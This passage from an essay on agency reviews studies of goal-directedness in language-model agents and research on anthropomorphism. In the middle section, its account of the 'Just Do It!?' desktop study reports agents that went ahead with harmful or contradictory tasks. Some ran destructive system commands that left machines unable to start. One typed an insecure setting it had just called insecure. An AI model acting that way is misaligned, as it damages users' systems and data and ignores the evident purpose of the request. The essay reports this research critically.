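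Comparing agency to velocity creates a problem for anyone who believes in agency in the full sense. Whether a sleeping passenger is moving depends on the frame of reference. If agency were just like velocity, no frame-independent fact would settle whether a bacterium is an agent. Those who ground agency in self-maintenance can reply that a starving bacterium falls apart in every frame. A critic may answer that someone still has to decide when a damaged cell stops being the same system, which is true in borderline cases but hardly matters once a cell has dissolved.

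Some frames for agency can also be better than others, whereas no inertial frame is a better standard of rest than another. Dennett's contrast between the centre of gravity and the lost sock centre illustrates how frames can differ in quality. Both centres depend on a choice of what to include, but only the centre of gravity is useful in explanations.

### Looking inside

If a system's behaviour fits too many descriptions, its internal workings might show which one is correct. Barandiaran and colleagues look for self-maintaining organisation, and Block looks for processing richer than retrieval from a list. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a more direct search for goals, in which Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from the internal activity of neural networks. Xu and Rivera used networks trained with sparse feedback as examples of goal-directed systems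 and networks trained with dense feedback as the contrast.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, and that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be directed at cheese, although nothing in its head represents cheese as such. To test the approach, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

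They conclude from this that networks do not directly encode goals, but the experiment cannot support so strong a claim. Running a network on a few examples would usually show which task it had learned, and its weights determine its outputs on those examples. The weights must therefore contain this information in a form that these classifiers failed to extract.

Brett Kagan and his colleagues ask for something easier to measure than a goal. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they reject the idea that agency depends on a frame, because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. They sort systems by how they transform their input I into a response R, leaving aside random noise:

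- Class I systems are reactive and have no memory: R(t) = α(t) I(t), where the multiplier α never depends on the input.
- Class II systems transform the input by a fixed rule T, which can involve an internal state that carries traces of the past: R(t) = T[I(t)].
- Class III systems have a rule that changes with their own activity: R(t) = T_t[I(t)], and T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t)).

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Their examples are simulated electronic components. A memristor's resistance depends on the current that has previously flowed through it, which puts it in Class II. It reaches Class III when they add slow feedback that adjusts the strength and baseline of its input according to its recent activity. When the same wave repeats, the ordinary memristor settles into a repeating response, while the adaptive one's response keeps shifting.

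The classes depend more on how we describe a system than Kagan and colleagues hope. The adaptive memristor also obeys fixed equations, in which the strength and baseline of its input are two more variables. An engineer who counted these variables as part of the internal state could put it in Class II. We can rewrite any changing rule as a fixed one in this way, just as we can write any learner's behaviour as one fixed function of its whole history. Kagan and colleagues' own examples show how easily the classification can shift, since they list classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

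One of their measurements has a similar problem. They feed each component a wave whose frequency rises from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second and track how strongly the component responds. The adaptive memristor's response grows, while the ordinary one's stays roughly constant after an initial adjustment. But a simple electronic filter, which they place in Class II, also responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others, and its rule never changes. The shifting response to a repeated wave is better evidence of a changing rule, because the input stays the same.

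The condition may still help rule systems out, if researchers agree beforehand on what counts as state and what counts as rule, but it cannot show that a system is an agent. The adaptive memristor, for example, adjusts itself towards target values for the average of its internal state and for how much its activity varies, but its designers chose both values.

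## What do tests on language-model agents show?

A mouse that goes to the cheese only half the time scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, whether it is indifferent to cheese or can't smell it. This is a serious problem for measuring goal-directedness in language models, because a model may fail at a task whether or not it is able to do it.

### Ability and pursuit

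In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish a model's inability to achieve a goal from its failure to pursue it. They defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. To measure it, they tested a model's abilities one at a time and then checked whether it used them in a larger task.

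Their tasks take place in a simple world of three to five blocks, which the model controls by typing commands. Each block is 5 to 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement is typically out by about 10 per cent, so it needs several measurements to get a good estimate. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks.

Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. If R stands for the average height of a tower, the score is

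GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

Suppose that towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, and a model's towers average 16.5 but would average 17 if it measured as well as it could. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it builds the best towers its measurements allow.

In other tasks, the model had to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

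Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead without them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model.

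The results bear mainly on context sensitivity, especially on whether a system keeps pursuing its goal. The models put less effort into measuring accurately when they needed the measurements to build a tower than when they only had to measure, although accuracy mattered just as much. Everitt and colleagues checked that longer texts did not explain the drop, and report that the models nearly always understood how to approach the task.

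However, a low score need not mean that a model pursues goals weakly, because it may be pursuing a different goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only for the goal in the prompt.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of such measures in general, but they think this one might work in cases that cause problems for others. One of their examples is a stone that craves cheese. A stone can't move, so the best it could do is no better than chance. The denominator is then zero and the stone gets no score, which seems right because its behaviour is no evidence either way.

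### Moving the goal and adding a key

A maze makes it easy to change the situation while keeping the task the same. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave mazes to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. They told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one step at a time.

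The model tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to dense mazes. A step counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route. About 97 per cent of steps were correct on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Every step was correct in open rooms, but two-thirds were in the densest mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then altered the grids without making them harder. They reflected each grid, rotated it, transposed it (so that rows became columns), or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A policy that had only learned to go right would have done worse when the goal moved to the left.

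The model passed this mild test of intervention sensitivity, but the test is much easier than the one a rat faces when its food goes bad. Before every step, the prompt gave the goal's location and an instruction to go there, so the model never had to discover that anything had changed.

Three further grids tested how the model handled a second object:

- When a locked door blocked the way and a key opened it, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.
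- When there was a key but no door, the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of attempts. It picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and three-quarters of its incorrect steps took it towards the key.
- When there were two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent), but with about 100 attempts of each kind this difference could easily be chance.

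Fetching a key to open a door is a clear case of treating one thing as a means to another. Removing the door makes picking up the key pointless, roughly as contingency degradation makes pressing a lever pointless for a rat. The model usually left the key alone when the door was gone, so its behaviour depended on whether the key was useful, though not reliably.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model is drawn to keys because its training text associates them with progress in games. The prompt may also contribute, since it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening the door. A test that described the key in a single neutral line would help separate the two explanations.

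### Reading a map from a model's activations

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a wrong step comes from a poor grasp of the maze or from a failure to pursue the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A probe is a much smaller program that learns to predict some fact from those numbers. To build one, researchers record the activations for many grids, label each recording with what was on the grid, and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe then does well on new grids, the activations must contain information about what is on the grid.

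The probe took the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether that square held a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. On grids 11 squares wide, it was right about 76 per cent of the time. A linear probe, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, was right 39 per cent of the time, so the activations encode this information in a fairly complicated form. The map built from the predictions placed the goal and the agent within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

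GPT-OSS-20B writes out some reasoning before it answers. During this reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of a probe for the model's next step rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Longer plans were harder to recover. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the next five steps correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings towards choosing its next move.

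They then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on its own map. On average, 58 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The reverse comparison weakens this conclusion. Of the steps that were wrong on the decoded map, 87 per cent were right on the real grid when grids were small and 61 per cent when they were large. Overall, the model's steps also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map. The model must therefore have been using information that the probe did not recover, which is unsurprising because the grid was still in its prompt. Agreement with the decoded map rose when Arghal and colleagues let the map include several possible positions for the goal and the agent, but this is partly automatic,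 because more steps then count as correct.

### Information that a model contains but may not use

A probe can decode the goal's location from a model's activations even if that information plays no part in choosing the next step. The probe's success is evidence of a correlation between the activations and the goal's location. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

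Arghal and colleagues tried this with a method called activation patching. They took pairs of small grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent, which changed the correct step. While the model worked on one grid, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other. If the replaced activations contained the location the model was relying on, the model should have taken the correct step for the other grid.

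Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's step in 456 runs. Replacing them in every layer at once did change it, but only where the model processed the grid or just before it answered. In a control test with 144 runs, where both grids called for the same step, the step stayed the same, so replacing activations did not simply disrupt the model.

The model may still use the goal's location despite the negative result, because the same information may be spread over many layers, and the unchanged layers could compensate for the changed one. The positive result isn't very specific. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to giving it a different grid, and nobody doubted that the grid affects what the model does. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the map the probe decoded guides the model's steps.

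Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a more direct gap between what a model's activations contain and what the model does. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and a small and a larger version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In one task, the model had to reach a goal on a grid five squares wide, but it could observe only the adjacent squares and had to remember the rest. The models often went back and forth between the same squares, and the small Qwen model reached the goal in only 13 per cent of attempts.

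Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict how far the model would be from the goal after each possible move, given what it had observed so far. In 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The model chose a good move when the probe's ranking was wrong in less than 2 per cent. The pattern was similar, though less lopsided, in a simulated online shop where the models had to find and buy a product that matched a description.

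One could object that the probe, not the model, did the evaluating. The probe was trained on the right answers, so it may have combined facts about walls and positions that the model never combined. Luo and colleagues reply that the probe also ranked moves correctly when the model had to make a detour, where heading straight for the goal would be wrong. This weakens the objection, and a linear probe can't do much calculation of its own, but the evidence doesn't completely rule the objection out.

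Interventions again gave more complicated results. The direction that the probe used to read an action's value was not the best one for changing the model's choices, and pushing the activations in that direction had only small and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues then measured how activations normally change when the values of actions change, for example when a free square becomes blocked. Adding those changes to the activations influenced the model's choices more reliably. In the shop, a controller that combined this method with the probe raised the larger Qwen model's average score from 0.358 to 0.452, out of a maximum of 1.

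If this interpretation is right, the models resemble Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated metabolism, in which some states were better than others but the difference did not guide the system's behaviour. Information about which action is better counts towards agency only as far as it affects what the system does.

### Pressing on regardless

Agents that operate a computer can do too much, unlike the models in the block tasks, which often did too little. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) found this in *Just Do It!?*, which tested nine models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4, on a simulated desktop. Each model could read the screen, move the mouse and type, and each faced 90 tasks in which doing as asked would be a mistake.

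An AI judge read each agent's reasoning and actions, then decided whether the agent had set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it had succeeded. On a sample of 48 runs, the judge agreed with human assessors about 94 per cent of the time.

| Type of task | Example | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | Post the contents of a file as a comment, when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
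| Ambiguous | Run "the script" that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts and the wrong choice deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | Protect confidential files by letting everyone read and change them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Shayegani and colleagues call this behaviour blind goal-directedness. Claude Opus 4 set out to do the undesirable thing least often, at 63.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, at 95.5 per cent. Two small models rarely completed the undesirable action, mainly because they were not capable enough.

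Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often such agents go wrong in ordinary work. The tasks are more useful for finding out what changes the behaviour. One set of extra instructions, the contextual prompt, told the agents to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and similar matters. Another, the reflective prompt, also told them to pause before each step and consider whether to continue.

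Both prompts generally reduced undesirable behaviour, but by amounts that varied widely between models. The rate at which GPT-4.1 set out to do the undesirable thing fell from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent. For Claude Opus 4, the reflective prompt cut this rate from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent, and the contextual prompt cut the rate at which it carried out the behaviour from 38.9 to 12.2 per cent.

Interpreting the results as a sign of very strong goals fits some tasks better than others. One task was to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk. When agents failed through the ordinary menus, they sometimes tried powerful system commands, and occasionally left the machine unable to start. Walsh's account of goals would lead us to expect this switch to new means after a failure, even though the goal was impossible.

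With the confidential files, by contrast, carrying out the instruction defeats its stated purpose, because an agent that wanted to protect the files would not open them to everyone. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the requested setting was insecure, named a safer one, and then typed the insecure one anyway. This looks more like following the wording of a request than pursuing its goal.

Weak context sensitivity therefore seems the better explanation for many of these failures. The improvement with extra instructions suggests that the models could often take the wider situation into account but didn't unless prompted. This would also explain why models can seem to try too little in one study and too hard in another. A system that tends to take whatever step usually follows a request, without checking whether the step serves the intended result, will measure too few blocks and also open too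 many files. This is only a hypothesis, since the two studies used different tasks and models. Researchers could test it by keeping the wording of a request fixed and changing only whether the requested step would achieve the stated purpose.

### Working out the rules of a new game

In all these studies, the model's prompt included instructions on what to do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a more demanding test of adaptation to novelty. It places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the system has to explore to find out what its actions do and what counts as success. Humans can solve all the environments.

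At the launch, the leading models of early 2026 scored below 1 per cent. Later models may score differently.

A score can also depend on the harness, the software that turns a language model into an agent (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*). A harness that keeps better records of what the agent has tried might raise the agent's score without any change to the model, so scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable.

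If adapting to new circumstances is evidence of agency, then in this case it is evidence about the model and harness together.

A high score would be strong evidence against the claim that such systems can succeed only when someone has told them what to do. Language models have also had trouble exploring mazes. In February 2026, Arghal and colleagues reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends in mazes where it could see only part of the grid, so they left such mazes out of their main experiments.

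Even a high score might not reflect adaptation to real novelty, because once a benchmark is public, developers can train models on similar games, which makes new ones less novel. Still, a system that does well has to find out which features of each environment matter, as the delivery robot did with vibration. It also has to work out the game's aim. But the game's designers chose that aim, and the system looks for it because someone gave it the task of playing.

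### Devaluation tests for language models

No published experiment seems to have given a language-model agent the full devaluation test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats. Contingency degradation, in which the agent would have to learn from experience that its action no longer affects the outcome, also appears to be untested.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. One starting point might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent. The researchers tested whether a model's preferences between starting points matched the value of the endings they were likely to lead to, and found that they increasingly did. They interpret this as a sign that models value some things as means to others. However, they measured stated preferences between described situations. No model had to act,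 and neither the values nor the probabilities changed after the model had learned them.

Everitt and colleagues changed the stated value of a task more directly. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash either an encouragement to "really go for it" or the remark "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Its performance rose somewhat with the encouragement and fell with the discouraging remark. One would expect a goal-directed agent to do less when the result doesn't matter. But people in stories and online discussions also do less when someone discourages them, and a model could reproduce that pattern without comparing its effort with the value of the result.

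Schulz and Scheuber (2026) examine this kind of doubt in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* In one study they discuss, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation text. They asked models from three other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original study therefore can't distinguish an anxious state from a likely continuation of the text. None of 43 published studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them had ruled out text continuation as an explanation.

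They recommend changing a system through the consequences of its actions instead of through description. For example, an experimenter could let an agent discover that a reward is now worthless by trying to spend it, instead of telling the agent so. The model has less to imitate if nothing in the text describes the expected reaction.

How much the source of a model's skill matters depends on the claim. If intervention sensitivity is a disposition to adapt appropriately, a model that reads "this coupon has expired" and stops collecting coupons has shown it, whatever the source of its skill. The source does matter to the claim that the model resembles a rat with a goal, because that claim depends on how the model comes to stop, which is in dispute.

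*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test that avoids descriptions almost entirely. A model would explore an unfamiliar maze. After each choice, experimenters would shift its internal activity along a direction they associate with doing well or badly, instead of giving it a reward or telling it how it had done. If the shift works like a reward, the model should learn during the conversation to seek some places and avoid others. Experimenters could then reverse the shifts and check whether the model's choices reversed too. This would test learning from consequences, but a complete devaluation test would also require changing an outcome's value separately from the action that leads to it.

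### Whose goal is it?

Suppose GPT-OSS-20B reaches the goal square in a maze. It may have been aiming to reach the square marked G, to do whatever the prompt asked, or to produce the kind of answer that earned a high score in training. All three aims would lead to the same steps. An experimenter can help distinguish the first from the other two by asking the model to avoid G. If the model then keeps away, it was probably not aiming for G as such, but it may still have had either of the other aims.

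Something can follow instructions and still have goals of its own. A courier delivers parcels to whatever addresses she is given, but she does the job for her own reasons, such as paying her rent, and these explain why she accepts instructions and when she would stop. To find a counterpart in a language-model agent, researchers would have to look for a tendency that stays the same when the instructions change and that affects which instructions the agent follows. Training a model to be helpful or to avoid harm might produce such a tendency, which could sometimes override a user's request.

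Even a tendency of that kind might not be the agent's own in the sense the self-maintenance account requires. An agent that refuses to post a death threat whatever the prompt says has a stable standard, but its refusal doesn't show whether failing to meet that standard would be bad for the agent. None of these tests measured that, so even a perfect score on all of them wouldn't settle the question.

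## How do observers see too much agency, or too little?

People readily say that a chatbot wants to help them, but few would say that a bacterium wants sugar. On the self-maintenance account, however, only the bacterium has anything to gain. If that account is right, people see agency in the chatbot, which has none, and miss it in the bacterium. An observer who becomes more sceptical will make the first mistake less often but the second more often, so reducing both requires better evidence.

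### Triangles with motives

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story.

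Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of people they were. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. Of a further 44 who watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. The details of the movement seem to guide what people see. Some students saw the large triangle as strong, for example, probably because it won the fight and not because of its size.

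People can call a triangle a bully without believing that it is one, and Heider and Simmel did not test whether the students' descriptions were correct. Their own summary of the film uses words like "fight" and "chases" because they thought a purely geometrical account would be too hard to follow. The students also had some reason to see purpose in the film, since somebody had moved the cardboard shapes a little between exposures to produce those scenes. If the students made a mistake, it was in attributing that person's purpose to the triangles.

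### The secretary and the program

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that conversed in typed text. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who keeps patients talking by restating their remarks. When a user typed that her boyfriend "made me come here," the program swapped the pronouns and returned the sentence. When she mentioned her mother, it responded with a request to hear more about her family.

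Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was a machine. According to his 1967 account, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He wrote in 1976 that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People now call the tendency to read too much understanding into a program the ELIZA effect.

The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reports that nobody has identified the secretary, and that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" whose conversation Weizenbaum published. That conversation survives in several versions and was tidied up before publication. The secretary may also have asked for privacy without believing that the program was listening, just as a person may want privacy while writing in a diary.

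The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that modern language models differ from ELIZA in an important way, because the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on the impression alone. But a system that copes with many more questions has also passed more tests, which is some evidence about its abilities, if not about whether it has goals.

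### What fluent language does to observers

Babies seem to treat conversation as a sign of agency. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which 12- to 13-month-old infants watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which answered in beeps of varying pitch. The box looked like no agent they knew, but taking turns in conversation is one of the cues that most reliably lead infants to infer agency.

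In adults, the effect does not depend on a face, a voice or a name. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, had 306 people judge translations in a plain-text tool with no persona or chat. People who thought the translations were better also tended to think the system was more intelligent, and those who thought it was more intelligent tended to credit it with more ability to understand, anticipate and plan. These are correlations between answers that people gave at about the same time, so they don't show that good output causes people to see agency.

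Mao and colleagues also compared two versions of each translation, one that a language model had made easy to read and one that researchers had revised to stay closer to the original. When the originals were simple stories, the more faithful version earned higher quality ratings, and ratings for intelligence and agency followed the same pattern. For difficult literary prose, quality ratings did not differ reliably. This exploratory analysis suggests that people respond to how well a system appears to do its job, not only to how easily its sentences read.

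People's views on whether such systems are agents are mixed, however. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, participants gave chatbots moderate ratings for agency on average, yet most described them in mechanical terms when asked to explain. When the question was whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, the most common explanation, given by about 39 per cent, was that they are only programmed code. A moderate rating may therefore reflect uncertainty about the question as much as a belief that chatbots are partly agents.

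Many critics blame the way journalists and companies talk about AI for making people see too much agency in it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 participants. Some read articles that said AI models "think" and "make decisions", and others read the same articles with neutral phrases instead. The wording made no substantial difference to their views on who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, or several other matters. A text about the dangers of AI did change people's views, so the experiment could detect a change.

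Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI after a single reading session and did not ask directly whether AI systems have minds or goals. Asking about mental capacities may give a different result. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people attribute different mental capacities to a model when it is presented as a companion.

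Expertise offers limited protection against anthropomorphism. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common and increasing in work on language models. Some of this is shorthand, as when a biologist writes that a gene "wants" to spread. But they argue that the assumptions behind the terms, such as that a model must reason in ordinary language, also shape research.

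### Signals that used to come only from living things

For most of history, anyone who heard fluent and relevant replies could safely assume they came from a person. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people use this as a rule of thumb and attribute a mind to whatever speaks this way.

*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) builds an evolutionary argument on the same observation. While human social abilities were evolving, sustained and responsive communication came only from living bodies that had to maintain themselves and could be hurt or killed. Such communication therefore reliably indicated an agent, and human brains came to expect one wherever it occurred. Conversational language models now produce it without a body to maintain. The expectation persists, so people respond to a chatbot as an agent even if they know it isn't one.

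Macrine argues that puppets, masks and recorded voices are not earlier exceptions, because each has a living person behind it and none can hold a conversation of its own in real time. This argument depends on whether the people behind something take part in the conversation. The millions of people whose writing a language model learned from might also be said to be behind it, but they take no part in its conversations.

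Macrine's distinctive claim is that people's immediate responses to a system depend on the signals it gives, not on what they say they believe about it. She proposes testing this with two systems that run on the same model. One would only display text, while the other would also have a synthetic voice and speak in the first person. Experimenters would tell everyone that neither system has any understanding or inner life, and check that they accepted this. If Macrine is right, people will describe the two systems alike afterwards but will disclose more to the one with the voice, follow its advice more often and excuse its errors more readily. It will count against her claim if these responses match people's stated beliefs or don't differ between the systems.

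The evidence partly supports the idea. Macrine cites an experiment with 2,165 participants in which adding a synthetic voice to a language model made people rate it as more human-like and its information as more accurate. But *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) suggests that people may consciously treat a machine's irony as intended while their brain responses register that its source is artificial. If so, the immediate response can be more sceptical than the conscious judgement, and Macrine's account would need to explain when each pattern occurs.

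Macrine's argument also assumes a view of what agency requires. She considers it a mistake to see an agent in a chatbot because the chatbot does not maintain itself. But she accepts that language models can solve problems in a goal-directed way, and she classes this as a form of agency. Someone who thinks this form is enough would say that people who see an agent in a chatbot are sometimes right, even if they form that belief in an unreliable way.

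### Denying what is there

Under-attribution can spread by retelling, as it did when popular accounts of the digger wasp left out the wasps that soon changed their routine.

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" in the 1990s for refusing to see human-like traits in animals, or animal-like traits in ourselves. He objected to describing the laughter of a tickled chimpanzee as vocalised panting. Chimpanzees and humans shared an ancestor only several million years ago. De Waal argued that if they behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar processes cause the behaviour. A scientist who explains the two species' behaviour differently needs evidence for the difference.

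This argument is strong for apes, weaker for wasps and of no direct use for language models. A chatbot resembles people because developers trained it on what people wrote, so we can't infer from the resemblance alone that it works the way people do.

In *Anthropomorphism, Anthropectomy, and the Null Hypothesis* (2014), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss use "anthropectomy" for wrongly denying an animal a human-like property, and examine how this denial gets into research methods. Researchers often take the absence of a capacity as their null hypothesis, the assumption they keep unless the data count strongly against it. They also tend to regard a false positive as worse than a false negative. Andrews and Huss argue that statistics doesn't require either choice. Failing to reject a hypothesis also doesn't show that it is true.

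An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test wrongly finds a capacity in 5 per cent of the species that lack it, and detects it in 40 per cent of those that have it. Before the test, a researcher thinks it equally likely that a certain species has the capacity or lacks it. If the result is negative, the probability that the species has it is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

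The negative result has lowered the probability that the species has the capacity from 50 to 39 per cent. A report that the species "showed no evidence" of the capacity would be accurate, but many readers would conclude that it is absent.

Another bias is what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated picture of how humans perform. For example, a critic may deny that a chimpanzee knows what a rival can see, on the grounds that it only uses the direction of the rival's head, even though people often use the same cue. Buckner later applied the idea to neural networks, arguing that humans share some of the faults critics find in them. In the block task, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to repeat its measurements, a failure many people will recognise in themselves. Before treating this as a sign of weak agency, we would want to know how often people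 do the same.

### Human-centred bias about AI

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) identifies two ways of underestimating language models. Both rely on a distinction between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, what it can do under ideal conditions. Psychologists accept that a nervous student can fail an exam despite knowing the subject. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers rarely make the same allowance for language models.

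They call the first bias auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something incidental to the task may have caused it. In one case they discuss, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no such preparation. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

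The way a question is asked can have a similar effect. A model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. Limits on computation can also matter, since many models solve a problem only if they can write out intermediate steps. A network that has learned a general method may still make mistakes because answers it memorised earlier interfere with that method.

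Observers could excuse every failure by appealing to incidental factors. To prevent this, researchers can name the factor and remove it. If someone claims that a model failed a puzzle about letter sequences only because it counts badly, researchers can give it a tool that counts. If it still fails, bad counting was not the only cause.

Their other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a system lacks a competence because it doesn't work as humans do. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person would use that method. Millière and Rathkopf still rule out some mechanisms. A giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not deal with new sums.

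Millière and Rathkopf define bias as reasoning without adequate justification. They write about cognitive abilities, not agency, but their definition helps to judge whether it is chauvinism to require that an agent maintain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues argue for this requirement on the grounds that precariousness explains how a norm can be a system's own. The requirement is therefore not a prejudice, even if one rejects the argument. Requiring carbon chemistry merely because all known agents contain it would be much closer to prejudice.

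### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a rule that still influences research on animals. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony first lift the latch by chance, when he put his head through the railings to look out, as he often did. After many more attempts, Tony did it smoothly. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood how latches work.

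Morgan's canon is good advice against taking an impressive performance at face value, but we can't use it to decide which error to prefer. It depends on a scale of higher and lower faculties, and there is no agreed scale for machines. Continuing text well enough to operate a computer for hours may take far more complicated machinery than a bacterium needs to pursue a simple goal, even though "it is only continuing the text" sounds lower than "it is pursuing a goal".

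Simplicity can also support either kind of explanation. Explaining a chimpanzee's behaviour with fewer faculties may require more evolutionary changes, because chimpanzees and humans would then have come to behave alike by separate routes. De Waal relied on the simplicity of having fewer evolutionary changes, which favours the "higher" explanation.

A lower explanation can be possible without being probable. Some lookup table could reproduce anything a person does, so anyone who applied Morgan's canon without limit would never credit other people with goals. Morgan himself later added that the canon does not exclude a higher explanation when we already have independent evidence that the animal has the faculty. The choice then depends on how well each explanation fits the evidence, which the canon does not help us judge. Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who says of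 such biases that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

### Why a language model's behaviour is weak evidence

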